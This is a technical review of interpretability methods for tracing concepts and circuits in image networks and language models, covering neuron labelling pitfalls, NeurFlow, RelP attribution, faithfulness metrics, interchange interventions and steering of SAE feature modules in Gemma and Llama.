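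Bolukbasi and colleagues annotated 25 randomly chosen neurons and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four collections of text. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most strongly activated a neuron and in 82% of the equivalent sets for random directions, but in only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. Because random directions produce clear patterns about as often as neurons do, such a pattern is not evidence that a neuron is a special unit. The researchers attribute these misleading patterns partly to the structure of the activation space. Each collection occupies its own region, where sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so almost any direction leads to a cluster of related sentences.

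Similar problems have appeared with SAE features. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a model to write better descriptions, gives two examples. An existing label linked one feature to web development instructions, but texts written to match the label didn't activate the feature at all. It responded to the programming language Dart. Another feature was labeled as third-person singular verbs, but it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. These examples were chosen to show the new method's advantage, so they don't indicate how common such errors are. In Zhang and colleagues' test of rules for features, about two thirds of the rules failed on new tokens, which gives a better idea.

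A name can also be too abstract. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) warns that a feature may distinguish reasoning from other text only because it responds to cue words such as "wait". A researcher who labelled such a feature "reasoning" and then found a feature for "wait" in an earlier layer might conclude that the model builds its concept of reasoning from a concept of hesitation, when both features detect the same word.

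Steering a group sometimes has the opposite effect to the one its label suggests. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt that led Llama to give harmful advice about taking pills in 28% of 50 responses. When they switched off a group labelled "pills safety redirect", the share rose to 88%, as the label would suggest. But when they doubled the activity of a group labelled "safety refusal trigger", the share rose to 66% instead of falling. Incoherent responses also rose from 5% to 24%, so general disruption may explain part of the effect.

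#### "Wheel" and "car"

Names are most likely to mislead when a researcher wants to explain one concept by another. If an earlier group is named "wheel" and a later one "car", most people will assume that the network uses the first to build the second, because cars have wheels. But both names could be accurate even if the car group depends entirely on polished metal. Nobody would assume such a link between groups named "17" and "42" without measuring the connection.

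Automatic grouping can strengthen this impression. Patel and colleagues give GPT-5 mini the original prompt and the model's three most likely answers, and tell it to drop groups with no clear connection to the prompt's chain of reasoning or the predicted answer. They also tell it that a valid group "should feel connected to at least one other group in the graph". These instructions make a graph easier to read, but they lead GPT-5 mini to keep groups that fit a plausible story. The method also ignores the features' layers and the attribution between them, so a sensible sequence of names is no evidence that the groups themselves form a sequence.

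Patel and colleagues treat the graphs as a source of hypotheses. To test the names, a researcher can write down in advance how each group should respond to a bicycle, a car with hidden wheels and a round clock face. If the "wheel" group fires on the clock, the researcher needs to rename it before testing whether the car group depends on it.

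## Measuring the connections between groups in different layers

To show that a network builds a car group from a wheel group, researchers have to measure how much the later group's activity depends on the earlier group's. The network's weights are an incomplete measure because they don't reflect how active the earlier neurons are on real inputs. In the experiment by Rajaram and colleagues, removing the neurons with the largest weights also hardly changed accuracy. Most methods therefore run the network on real inputs and score each connection by attribution or ablation. The result is a graph whose nodes are neurons or groups and whose edges are the scored connections.

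### NeurFlow

Cao and colleagues developed NeurFlow to build such graphs for groups of neurons in image classifiers. They tested it on ResNet50 and GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). NeurFlow starts from the output neuron for one class, such as "bee", and finds the neurons in the previous layer that affect it most. It then repeats the search for each of those neurons, working back layer by layer.

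#### Finding the core neurons

The inputs are images that the network assigns to the chosen class. NeurFlow uses each image whole and also cuts it into overlapping patches with a half or a quarter of its width and height, which gives about 2,500 patches in total. It defines a neuron's concept as the 50 patches that activate the neuron most strongly.

This definition gives a direct way to measure whether a neuron depends on a set of neurons in the previous layer. A researcher switches the set off, finds the 50 patches that now activate the later neuron most strongly, and counts how many were in the original 50:

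loss = patches in both lists / 50

A loss of 1 means the neuron's concept is unchanged, and a loss of 0 means all 50 patches have changed. Ideally, the core neurons are the 16 whose removal gives the lowest loss, but a layer of 1,000 neurons contains more than 10³⁴ sets of 16, which is too many to test.

NeurFlow instead scores each earlier neuron separately with integrated gradients, an attribution method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017. If x is the activation of the earlier neuron and y the activation of the later one, the score is

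score = x × (average of ∂y/∂x as x rises from 0 to its actual value)

Averaging the gradient corrects an error that can come from using the gradient at a single point. Suppose the later neuron subtracts 1 from its input x and sets negative results to zero, so y = max(0, x − 1). If x is 3, y is 2. The gradient at x = 3 is 1, so multiplying x by the gradient gives 3, which is more than the later neuron's activation. As x rises from 0 to 3, the gradient is 0 for the first third of the distance and 1 for the rest, so its average is 2/3. The score is then 3 × 2/3 = 2, which is how much y would fall if x were zero.

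NeurFlow approximates this average with 50 steps. It adds up the scores over all positions in the feature maps and over the later neuron's 50 patches, then keeps the 16 earlier neurons with the largest absolute totals. These core neurons can therefore include ones that suppress the later neuron. When Cao and colleagues used between 30 and 190 patches instead of 50, at least 14 of the 16 core neurons stayed the same on average.

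#### Forming groups and weighting their connections

A polysemantic neuron's 50 patches may show several unrelated things, so NeurFlow divides them into semantic groups. It represents each patch by the average activation of every feature map in a layer and merges patches with similar averages. It chooses the number of groups with the best silhouette score. The minimum is two, so NeurFlow divides the patches of every neuron, even one that responds to a single concept.

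An earlier neuron may matter for some of these semantic groups and not for others, so NeurFlow scores the neuron separately for each group. It then divides each score by the sum of the absolute scores of all 16 core neurons. A weight of 0.3 means that the neuron accounts for 30% of the total attribution, counting positive and negative contributions alike.

NeurFlow groups the core neurons by comparing their semantic groups. For example, if one neuron's patches of petals resemble another's, the two neurons belong to the same neuron group. A neuron with several semantic groups can belong to several neuron groups, as in the matrix factorisation of Shafran and colleagues. The concept of a neuron group consists of all the patches in the matching semantic groups, and OpenAI's GPT-4o names it.

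The weight between two neuron groups is the sum of the weights between their members. Suppose an earlier group and a later group have two neurons each, and the four weights between them are 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and −0.05. The group weight is 0.55. An earlier group with only one neuron and weights of 0.40 and 0.10 would have a group weight of 0.50, although that neuron has a stronger effect than either member of the pair. Cao and colleagues chose the sum so that it would reflect both the number and the strength of the connections. However, positive and negative weights cancel, so a group weight near zero may result from two strong effects in opposite directions.

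GPT-4o can also describe how the earlier groups form the later one, and Cao and colleagues show an example for the great white shark. GPT-4o is allowed to answer that two groups don't match, but its descriptions are not independent evidence that the earlier groups form the later one, because Cao and colleagues tell it in the instructions that they "combine to form the higher level feature".

#### How well the scores predict the effects of ablation

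Cao and colleagues first tested whether the core neurons affect later neurons more than random sets of the same size do. For each layer, they took 50 later neurons from ten classes and compared the core neurons with 100 random sets, using sets of 10, 30 and 50 neurons, for a total of 15,000 comparisons per layer in each network. Removing the core neurons changed the later neuron's concept more on average in every case. A few random sets had a larger effect than the core neurons, but the difference was negligible.

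Random sets are easy to beat if most neurons in a layer have little effect on any given later neuron. NeurFlow's advantage was smaller in a more demanding comparison, against the 16 neurons with the largest weights into the later one. In ResNet50, the average loss was 0.082 lower for NeurFlow's neurons, so removing them replaced about four more of the 50 patches. In GoogLeNet, the loss was 0.013 lower, a difference of less than one patch.

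They also tested the whole network on 50 classes, masking either the core neurons or all the other neurons in the layer. Masking the core neurons lowered accuracy much more than masking the same number of random neurons. The difference was largest in layer 5a of GoogLeNet, where masking the core neurons reduced accuracy almost to zero, while masking random ones hardly changed it. Keeping only the core neurons preserved much more accuracy than keeping only random ones.

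The results of this second version were unstable when Cao and colleagues allowed only 4 or 8 core neurons for each later neuron. With 20 or 24, the loss of accuracy was negligible in most layers. The whole circuit can be much larger, because these limits apply to each later neuron separately. If the output neuron has 16 core neurons and each of those has 16 of its own, the next layer down can contain up to 256. The masking tests measure the effect on the network's answer, so they are good evidence that the core neurons matter for the class, but they don't show that the weight between two particular groups is right.

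The third test checks the weights more directly. For ten later neurons, Cao and colleagues drew 500 random sets of 1 to 50 earlier neurons and switched each set off. They then compared the change in the later neuron's concept with the sum of the set's absolute scores. For single neurons, the correlation between the two was above 0.6 in every layer of both networks and almost perfect in several layers of ResNet50. Of the other attribution methods they tried, only a variant of integrated gradients did about as well.

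The correlation fell as the sets grew. Cao and colleagues consider this acceptable because NeurFlow works with small sets. One possible reason for the decline is that large random sets all have similar total scores, which makes any correlation harder to detect. Another is that neurons may compensate for or depend on each other, in which case their separate scores don't add up to their joint effect. This would be a problem for NeurFlow's group weights, because each is a sum of separate scores.

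#### Petals, green backgrounds and bees

Cao and colleagues also used NeurFlow to investigate a suspected error in ResNet50. Younghyun Kim and colleagues had generated captions for images, looked for recurring words, and concluded in 2024 that the network's "bee" class was biased towards flower petals. The captions showed that petals were correlated with the answer "bee", but not that petals caused the answer.

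In the last block of ResNet50, NeurFlow found groups for pink petals, green backgrounds and bees. The green background group was a new finding. To measure how strongly a group responds to an image, Cao and colleagues divide each neuron's activation by its highest value and take the geometric mean over the five most typical neurons in the group. The result is high only if all five are active. Most images that the network misclassified as bees scored high for pink petals and green backgrounds.

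When they then masked the neurons in each of these groups, the probabilities changed drastically and the network no longer answered "bee", while masking random neurons made almost no difference. To check the names of the groups, they looked for the images in which masking each group lowered the bee logit most. These images matched the names, showing petals, green backgrounds or bees, depending on the group.

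The experiment is better evidence than the captions because it changes the network. It shows that both groups support the answer "bee", but it doesn't fully separate the groups' concepts. Pink petals usually appear in front of green leaves, and a neuron in the petal group may also belong to the bee group. Editing the petals out of a photograph but leaving the leaves would help separate the concepts. The experiment tests only the connection from the last block to the output, not the connections between hidden layers through which the network might build "petal" from simpler shapes and colours.

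### Other nodes for image networks

Researchers can also build a graph of concepts without assigning each concept to a group of neurons. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) uses points in a layer's activation space as nodes. To find them, the method divides each image into segments by clustering the network's activations, starting at the highest layer. It then passes each segment through the network separately and clusters the resulting activations. The centre of each cluster is a node.

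To score an edge, the method trains a linear classifier to separate the earlier concept's segments from random images, which gives a direction for the earlier concept. For each segment of the later concept, the method then uses a gradient to check whether a small step in that direction would bring the later layer's activation closer to the later concept's centre. The edge weight is the share of segments for which it would. A weight of 0.9 means that the activation would move closer in 90% of segments, but the movement could be tiny in all of them.

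Kowal and colleagues made one of their graphs for the class "tow truck" in VGG16, an older image network. A ninth-layer concept they call "wheel on the road" has edges from eighth-layer concepts for wheels and areas of asphalt. This appears to be a clear case of composition, though the way the method divides the images may contribute to it. The method cuts each layer's segments out of the segments for the layer above, so a segment showing a wheel on a road will naturally yield smaller segments of wheel and road, whether or not the network combines the two.

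Kowal and colleagues tested the nodes by suppressing one random concept in each of four layers, for 50 classes. This reduced accuracy faster than suppressing random directions did. To test the edges, they averaged the weights along all paths from a concept to the class and found that concepts with stronger paths also had segments with higher logits for that class. But a concept typical of tow trucks could score high on both measures even if some edges between hidden layers were wrong. The researchers did not suppress an earlier concept and measure the effect on a later one.

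In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) used single neurons as nodes and measured the effect of one on another. For a given image, they set one neuron to zero and recorded how far the activation of each neuron in the next layer fell. They counted any increase as zero and divided each fall by the total, so the scores sum to 1. These scores come from ablations, so they don't depend on a gradient being accurate.

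A connection also has to pass a second test based on the images that activate the two neurons most strongly. The overlap is

overlap = images in both top lists / images in the earlier neuron's top list

Kwon and colleagues keep a connection only if this overlap is above the average for the layer and the effect of the ablation is unusually large. They start with neurons that respond more strongly to the chosen image than to 99% of other images, then follow the connections forwards. Each starting neuron gives one circuit. A photograph of a scoreboard gave 17 circuits, including ones for sky, flags and a clock.

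The overlap test removes connections that people would find hard to interpret, but it may also remove the ones that matter most for composition. For example, a wheel neuron's strongest images may be close-ups of bicycle wheels, while a car neuron's show whole cars, so the overlap would be small even if the car neuron depended on the wheel neuron. The method is better suited to finding a concept that becomes more specific from layer to layer. In one of the paper's main examples, from a photograph of a peacock, the concept goes from blue tones to blue scales and then to blue patterns on decorative objects. Because the method ignores increases, it also can't find an earlier neuron that suppresses a later one.

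Kwon and colleagues switched off whole circuits in four convolutional networks and measured the average logit over 100 images. It fell by 8.6 when they switched off the circuits and by 2.4 when they switched off the same number of random neurons. For neurons chosen from outside the circuits, the paper gives a fall of 1.74, although its figures for the four networks average 1.60. The fall from switching off circuits ranged from 4.4 in MobileNetV3 to 11.3 in ResNet101.

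The edge test covered only the last block of ResNet50. Removing the highest-scoring edges lowered performance and adding them raised it, but the gradient-based method of Rajaram and colleagues did slightly better on this test. In a separate survey of 33 people, more than 90% found the connections appropriate. The survey shows that the circuits make sense to people, but people can't tell from pictures whether the network uses a connection.

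### Connections in a language model

Measuring connections is harder in a transformer because the residual stream lets a neuron act directly on neurons in any later layer. If neuron i has activation aᵢ and output vector vᵢ, and a later neuron j responds to the pattern kⱼ, then neuron i adds

aᵢ (vᵢ · kⱼ)

to the input of neuron j, however many layers lie between them. This leaves out attention and the normalisation that rescales the residual stream before each block. In a model with 32 layers, researchers therefore have 496 pairs of layers to consider instead of 31 pairs of neighbours.

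Arora and colleagues measure these connections between individual MLP neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They treat the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two nodes, because it may have a different role at each. Attention can then connect a neuron at an early word to one at a later word.

#### RelP

Integrated gradients need several passes through the model for every score, and Arora and colleagues consider the results imprecise for deep networks. They instead use relevance patching (RelP), which needs only one backward pass. They developed it at the same time as Jafari and colleagues, who named it.

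RelP runs the model normally on a prompt and then replaces its nonlinear operations with simple multipliers before it calculates gradients. It makes three replacements:

- Normalisation divides each vector by a number that depends on the vector. RelP keeps that number fixed.
- Attention calculates how much each word draws from each earlier word. RelP keeps these proportions fixed.
- The nonlinear function in Llama's MLP blocks, called SiLU, multiplies its input x by a number σ(x) between 0 and 1. RelP keeps σ(x) fixed.

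For example, if x is 2, σ(x) is about 0.88 and SiLU outputs 1.76. The ordinary gradient there is 1.09, and multiplying it by the input gives 2.18, which is more than the output. With σ(x) held fixed, the gradient is 0.88, and multiplying it by the input gives exactly the output, 1.76.

Llama then multiplies the output of SiLU by a second number that also depends on the residual stream. If that number is 3, the neuron's activation is 1.76 × 3 = 5.28. Multiplying gradient by input assigns the full 5.28 to each factor, so the total is twice the activation. RelP therefore halves the gradient, which gives each factor 2.64. Arora and colleagues show that, with this correction, the contributions add up to the model's output, apart from any constant terms.

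A score that adds up correctly can still misrepresent the effect of an intervention. In this example, setting either factor to zero would remove the whole activation, not half of it. RelP also misses any effect that an earlier neuron has by changing the attention proportions, such as causing the model to draw information from "Dallas" instead of "Houston".

#### Direct and total effects

Suppose neuron A in layer 3 raises the activation of neuron C in layer 20 by 2 through the residual stream. A also activates neuron B in layer 10, which raises C's activation by another 5. The direct effect of A on C is 2, and its total effect is 7.

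The total effect estimates how C would change if a researcher switched off A and let the rest of the model respond. But a graph that showed a total effect of 7 from A to C and an effect of 5 from B to C would count the route through B twice. A reader might also conclude that C uses A's concept without an intermediate step. To calculate direct effects, Arora and colleagues block the gradient at every MLP layer between the two neurons. The gradient still flows through attention blocks, so a "direct" effect can include information that attention has moved from one word to another.

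They then convert the direct effect into what they call attribution flow:

flow = (contribution of A to C / activation of C) × contribution of C to the output

If C has an activation of 4 and A contributes 1 of it, A accounts for a quarter of C. If C contributes 2 to the output logits, the flow from A through C is a quarter of 2, or 0.5. The flow is useful for explaining an answer, but a claim about composition depends on A's share of C. The flow could be small because A hardly affects C or because C hardly affects the answer, and only the first is evidence against composition.

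#### Faithfulness and completeness

Once researchers have scored the neurons or edges, they keep the strongest and check whether this circuit accounts for the model's behaviour. Let m be a measure of that behaviour, such as the logit of the correct word minus the logit of an incorrect one. The faithfulness of a circuit is

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

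To measure completeness, researchers use the same formula but ablate the circuit and keep everything else. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because nothing outside it should be able to do the task. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 5 and ablating everything reduces it to 1. If the circuit alone gives 4.6 and the rest of the model alone gives 1.4, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9 and its completeness is 0.1.

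A circuit needs to score well on both faithfulness and completeness. If a model has two separate mechanisms for the same task, a circuit with only one of them could be highly faithful, but it would score poorly on completeness because the other mechanism still works.

#### Subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues tested their method on a benchmark by Marks and colleagues in which a model has to choose the singular or plural form of a verb. It contains four kinds of sentence:

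| Beginning of the sentence | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | is |
| The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

Each sentence has a partner that differs in whether the relevant noun is singular or plural, such as "The parent" for "The parents". For each kind of sentence, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs to find a circuit in Llama 3.1 8B and another 40 to test it. They ablated neurons by setting each one to its average activation.

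With RelP, a circuit of about 200 MLP neurons reached near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, although the model has roughly 459,000 MLP neurons at each word. With integrated gradients, circuits of hidden MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the entries of the MLP blocks' output vectors. The important output entries were also concentrated in the last two layers, while the important hidden neurons were spread more evenly through the model, which makes hidden neurons a better unit for tracing how a concept develops.

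RelP also found smaller circuits than integrated gradients when Arora and colleagues calculated the scores without the partner sentences. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, hidden neurons again gave much smaller circuits than output entries. But all three models are small open models, and grammatical agreement is a simple task, so circuits for harder tasks in the largest current systems may be much bigger.

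The 200 neurons are also only part of the mechanism. Arora and colleagues ablated only MLP neurons in this experiment, so the attention blocks kept working and could still carry the noun's number to the verb.

In a circuit of 500 nodes for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", the neurons at the subject were mostly in the middle layers and often related to the noun's number (singular or plural). One in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages. The neurons at the last word were mostly in late layers and related to the verb's form. One in layer 29 responds just before forms of "be", also in several languages. This order is consistent with the model computing the verb's number from the noun's, but the order would be the same if both came from some third source.

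Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and calculated the flow between every pair. Direct effects calculated with RelP gave the best circuits, ahead of total effects and integrated gradients. About 100,000 edges were enough for a faithfulness of over 80%. They describe this as 10% of the candidates, but they also give the number of candidates as up to 500,000, which would make it 20%. A thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs, which fits the figure of 500,000. Counting each pair in both directions would give about 10%, but connections can only run forwards.

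Either way, the connections are much less sparse than the neurons. If all 1,000 neurons remain in the circuit, 100,000 edges give each neuron an average of 100 incoming edges. A diagram in which three earlier groups feed one later group therefore leaves out a lot, unless many of these edges come from neurons with the same role. This is a practical reason to combine neurons into groups before drawing the graph, as Arora and colleagues did by hand for a question about the capital of Texas.

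The advantage of RelP may also depend on the task. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares ways of finding circuits of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, RelP and an older method that uses a single ordinary gradient both had an average error of 0.08 across five tasks in Llama 3.1. Two versions of integrated gradients had errors of 0.10 and 0.16.

### What an edge weight leaves open

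An edge weight depends on the inputs used to calculate it. RelP fixes the attention proportions and the other multipliers at their values for one prompt, so on another prompt the same two neurons may have a weaker connection or one with the opposite sign. Averaging over prompts gives a more general number, but opposite effects will cancel.

NeurFlow averages over the 50 patches on which the later neuron is most active, all taken from images that the network assigns to one class. The calculation therefore leaves out cases in which the earlier group is active and the later one is not. For example, a weight from "wheel" to "car" would come only from images that the network classifies as cars, so it could be large even if the car group were inactive on every image of a bicycle.

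The weights are also only estimates of an intervention's effect, and they can vary between versions of the same method. Arora and colleagues describe three ways of applying integrated gradients to hidden neurons. Some gradually change the model's input, while others change only the neuron's activation. Researchers can check the most important edges by changing the earlier group and measuring the effect on the later one. Kwon and colleagues do this for every edge, but only between neighbouring layers and for one neuron at a time.

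Researchers measure one neuron at a time because there are too many combinations to test. With n earlier neurons there are 2ⁿ possible sets to switch off, and even 20 neurons give more than a million. But scores for single neurons or single groups don't show whether a car group needs both a wheel group and a body group or responds to either, and neither do the network's weights. Researchers can find out by changing the two groups separately and then together, which is feasible once they have reduced thousands of neurons to a few groups.

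## Intervening on groups to see how concepts are combined

Suppose an image network has an earlier group of neurons for wheels, with activity a, and another for car bodies, with activity b. Each activity is either 0 or 1, and the two are equal in every photograph because a still earlier group, with activity s, drives both. A later group fires on cars. Its activity could follow any of these rules:

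- AND = ReLU(2a + 2b − 3)
- SUM = 0.5a + 0.5b
- OR = a + b − ReLU(a + b − 1)
- COPY = s

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Every rule gives 1 if a, b and s are all 1, and 0 if they are all 0. The rules fit the photographs equally well, but under COPY the network doesn't build the car group from the wheel and body groups.

### Why attribution can't identify the rule

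Integrated gradients, the method NeurFlow uses for its weights, averages the gradient as a and b rise together from 0 to 1. For AND, the gradient with respect to a is 0 until a and b each reach 0.75, and 2 after that, so the average is 0.5. For SUM, the gradient is 0.5 throughout. For OR, the gradient is 1 until a and b each reach 0.5, and 0 after that, so the average is again 0.5. The scores for b are the same. COPY doesn't depend on a or b, so both of its scores are 0.

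Integrated gradients can therefore rule out COPY, but it gives AND, SUM and OR identical scores. The scores must add up to the total change in the output, a property that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) call the completeness axiom in *Causal Abstraction*. So if a rule treats a and b alike and its output rises from 0 to 1, each input must get a score of 0.5.

The ordinary gradient at a = b = 1 differs between the rules but is misleading. Multiplied by the activity, it gives a score of 2 for AND, 0.5 for SUM and 0 for OR, so a researcher who relied on it would conclude that the OR group has no connection to wheels.

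### Setting the groups separately

A researcher can find the rule by showing the network a car, which keeps s at 1, and overwriting a and b with every combination of 0 and 1.

| Setting | AND | SUM | OR | COPY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a = 1, b = 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| a = 0, b = 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| a = 0, b = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Interaction | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

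The interaction is the part of the joint effect of a and b that is not the sum of their separate effects. If f(a, b) is the later group's activity, it is

interaction = f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

A positive interaction means that the two groups have a larger combined effect than the sum of their separate effects, as in a conjunction. A negative interaction means that they partly replace each other. SUM and COPY both have an interaction of 0, but SUM responds to a and b while COPY never changes.

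The table also shows that, for a photograph of a car, ablating one group at a time does not distinguish OR from COPY. Switching off a lowers AND by 1 and SUM by 0.5, but leaves OR unchanged because b is enough to keep it active. COPY is also unchanged. Switching off both groups tells them apart, since OR falls to 0 and COPY stays at 1.

The opposite experiment, in which the researcher switches everything off and restores one group, has the opposite weakness. Restoring a alone raises OR by 1 and SUM by 0.5, but does nothing for AND. The interaction is the difference between the two experiments:

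interaction = (effect of a when b is on) − (effect of a when b is off)

Activities in a real network are not limited to 0 and 1, so the researcher also has to decide how far to change them. Amplifying a group beyond its normal range can give the wrong answer. If a is 2 and b is 0, AND gives ReLU(4 − 3) = 1, so a group that normally needs both wheels and a body now fires for wheels alone.

### Steering the output is not enough

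Steering an earlier group and recording only the model's answer shows that the group influences the answer, but it doesn't rule out parallel paths. In the example, the wheels group might raise the probability of "car" directly while the later car group follows COPY.

The output can also suggest the wrong rule. Suppose a model chooses between two words, and the logit of "car" starts 4 below the logit of "bicycle". The wheel and body groups each raise it by 2, whatever the other does. The probability of "car" is then 1.8% with neither group, 11.9% with either one and 50% with both. In logits the interaction is 0, but in probabilities it is

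50 − 11.9 − 11.9 + 1.8 = 28 percentage points

When the wheel and body groups only add to the same logit, a researcher who looks at probabilities alone might conclude that the model has a conjunction of wheels and bodies somewhere. Measuring the later group's own activity avoids this mistake.

### Mediation

If an earlier group affects the output through a later one, the later group mediates the effect. To test this, a researcher changes the earlier group while holding the later group at its original activity. If the output no longer changes, the whole effect went through the later group.

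For example, suppose the car group's activity, m, follows the AND rule and the output is 3m + a. When a and b are both on, the output is 4. Switching off a reduces both m and the output to 0. If the researcher switches off a but holds m at 1, the output falls only to 3. Wheels therefore contribute 3 of the 4 points through the car group and the remaining point by another route. If the car group had followed COPY, holding m fixed would have made no difference.

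Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied this kind of analysis to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They explain it with the example of a drug that gives patients headaches, which they treat with aspirin. The drug affects the patients' health both directly and indirectly, through the aspirin. In a language model, a neuron or attention head takes the place of the aspirin.

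They studied gender bias, mainly in versions of GPT-2. In one example, after "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. To find how much of this change passed through a neuron, the researchers kept the original sentence but set the neuron's activity to what it would have been with "man".

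This measures the indirect effect from the other end. Geiger and colleagues instead make the full change, return the mediator to its old value and count what disappears. The two results are equal only if the mediator and the other routes don't interact. Let y(x, m) be the output, with x standing for the input's effect by all other routes, and let x′ and m′ be the values after the change. The two versions of the indirect effect are

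keeping the original sentence: y(x, m′) − y(x, m)

returning the mediator to its old value: y(x′, m′) − y(x′, m)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the interaction between x and m. Vig and colleagues found that the total effect was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which implies this interaction was small in their data. They considered this surprising for a nonlinear model, but they also found that some components amplified each other's effects.

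Mediation shows which groups an effect passes through, but not how a later group combines its inputs. An AND group and a SUM group could both carry the whole effect of the wheel group to the output. Like single ablations, mediation can also miss an input's role when another input is enough on its own. If the car group follows OR and the body group is on, switching off the wheel group doesn't change the car group, so there is no effect for the car group to carry.

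Holding a whole group fixed can also block unrelated information if its neurons are polysemantic. Path patching narrows the intervention to one connection. Researchers change the earlier group, hold chosen intermediate neurons at their original activities and record the later group's activity. They then rerun the original input with only the later group set to its recorded activity. This separates the earlier group's effect on the later one from effects that pass through the neurons held fixed.

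### Interchange interventions

In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs the network on one input, called the base, and replaces a group's activity with its activity on another input, called the source. Every group's activity is then one that a real input produces, which avoids the problem of setting a to 2. The combination of activities can still be unusual, because the intervention can make a and b differ, which they never do in the photographs.

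Two such swaps distinguish the rules for the car group. In the first, the base is a photograph of a car, and the researcher takes the value of *a* from a photograph without a car. The second reverses the roles of the two photographs.

| Rule | Car photograph, a changed to 0 | Photograph without a car, a changed to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 |
| SUM | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| OR | 1 | 1 |
| COPY | 1 | 0 |

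A later group that used only b would give the same results as COPY, so the researcher has to repeat the swaps with b.

#### Matching a network to an algorithm

Geiger and colleagues use interchange interventions to test whether an algorithm describes a network. The researcher writes down the algorithm and assigns a group of neurons to each of its variables. The researcher then replaces a variable's value with the value it takes on a different input, and does the same to the matching neurons in the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if corresponding interventions always have corresponding effects.

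Their main example is a task with two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables, p for whether the first pair matches and q for whether the second does, and it answers "true" if p and q are equal.

| Input | First pair | Second pair | p | q | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | triangle, triangle | triangle, square | true | false | false |
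| Source | square, triangle | triangle, triangle | false | true | false |
| Base with p from the source | – | – | false | false | true |

The algorithm predicts that replacing p will change the answer to "true", although both original inputs give "false". This prediction is useful because a group that stored only the final answer couldn't produce this change. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand in which four neurons represent p and four others represent q. There are 81 possible inputs, so there are 531,441 ways to choose a base input and a separate source input for each variable. The network and the algorithm gave the same answer in every case.

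When researchers train a network on this task instead, they can't tell from its weights whether it uses the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues report that distributed alignment search can find the variables by rotating a layer's activations into new coordinates. A variable may then depend on many neurons to different degrees, and two variables may share neurons. This suits concepts in superposition better than assigning each neuron to one variable, but it no longer gives a simple list of neurons for each variable.

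Real networks seldom match an algorithm exactly, so *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the practical aim as approximate causal abstraction. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, credits Wu and colleagues with making such tests practical for large language models in 2023.

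The score needs a baseline because many swaps shouldn't change the answer. With shapes drawn at random, the base and source have the same value of p in 5 out of 9 cases, so a group with no effect on the answer would score 56%. Swaps where the algorithm predicts a change are more informative.

Ablations can't provide this kind of evidence. Geiger and colleagues point out that an ablation tests whether a model uses a concept, but doesn't describe how. Switching off the neurons for p might ruin the network's answers, but this wouldn't show that the network compares p with q.

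### Country and relation modules in Gemma-2-2B

*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether combining groups of SAE features could produce new answers. Each question involved a concept and a relation, such as "China" and "capital city" in a question about China's capital. The three tasks covered 10 countries with 3 relations, 11 English words with 3 target languages, and 8 verbs with 5 changes, such as the past tense or an antonym. Gemma-2-2B answered all of these questions correctly.

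#### Finding the modules

They recorded SAE features of the residual stream in every layer and kept the five most active at each token. They linked features in neighbouring layers if their activations correlated above 0.9 across the tokens of the prompt. They then removed features that fire on more than 1% of tokens in a large collection of text. Each remaining set of connected features was a candidate module.

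To find the modules that mattered, the researchers ablated each candidate and measured how much the model's predictions changed. For most questions, only a few candidates had a large effect. The researchers chose the final modules by hand. For countries, they selected the modules whose ablation changed the answer most meaningfully. For the other tasks, no single candidate was good enough, so they merged several.

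The ablations gave clear results for countries. When asked for China's capital, the model originally gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. Without the China module, its most likely answers were Madrid at 39%, Warsaw at 10% and Rome at 9.5%. Without the capital module, its most likely answers were "the" and "China". The main China module was the same for prompts about the capital and the currency.

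#### Combining the modules

The researchers then switched off a module that matched the question and amplified another. They counted the intervention as a success if the model gave the right answer for the amplified module. They worded the questions differently from the prompts they used to find the modules.

| Task | New concept | New relation | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
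| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb changes | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For instance, the researchers asked the model for China's currency, switched off the modules for China and currency, and amplified those for Nigeria and capital. The model gave "Abuja" a probability of 70%. When they amplified the language module instead of the capital module, it gave "English", Nigeria's official language, a probability of 96%. In the larger Gemma-2-9B, changing both modules worked in 92% of cases for country facts.

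Groups worked better than single features. When Deng and colleagues used only the most influential feature of each country and relation module, the success rates for country facts were 83%, 83% and 75%. The country modules were also fairly specific, since ablating them left accuracy at 100% on other country questions and on verbs, and reduced it to 93% on translation.

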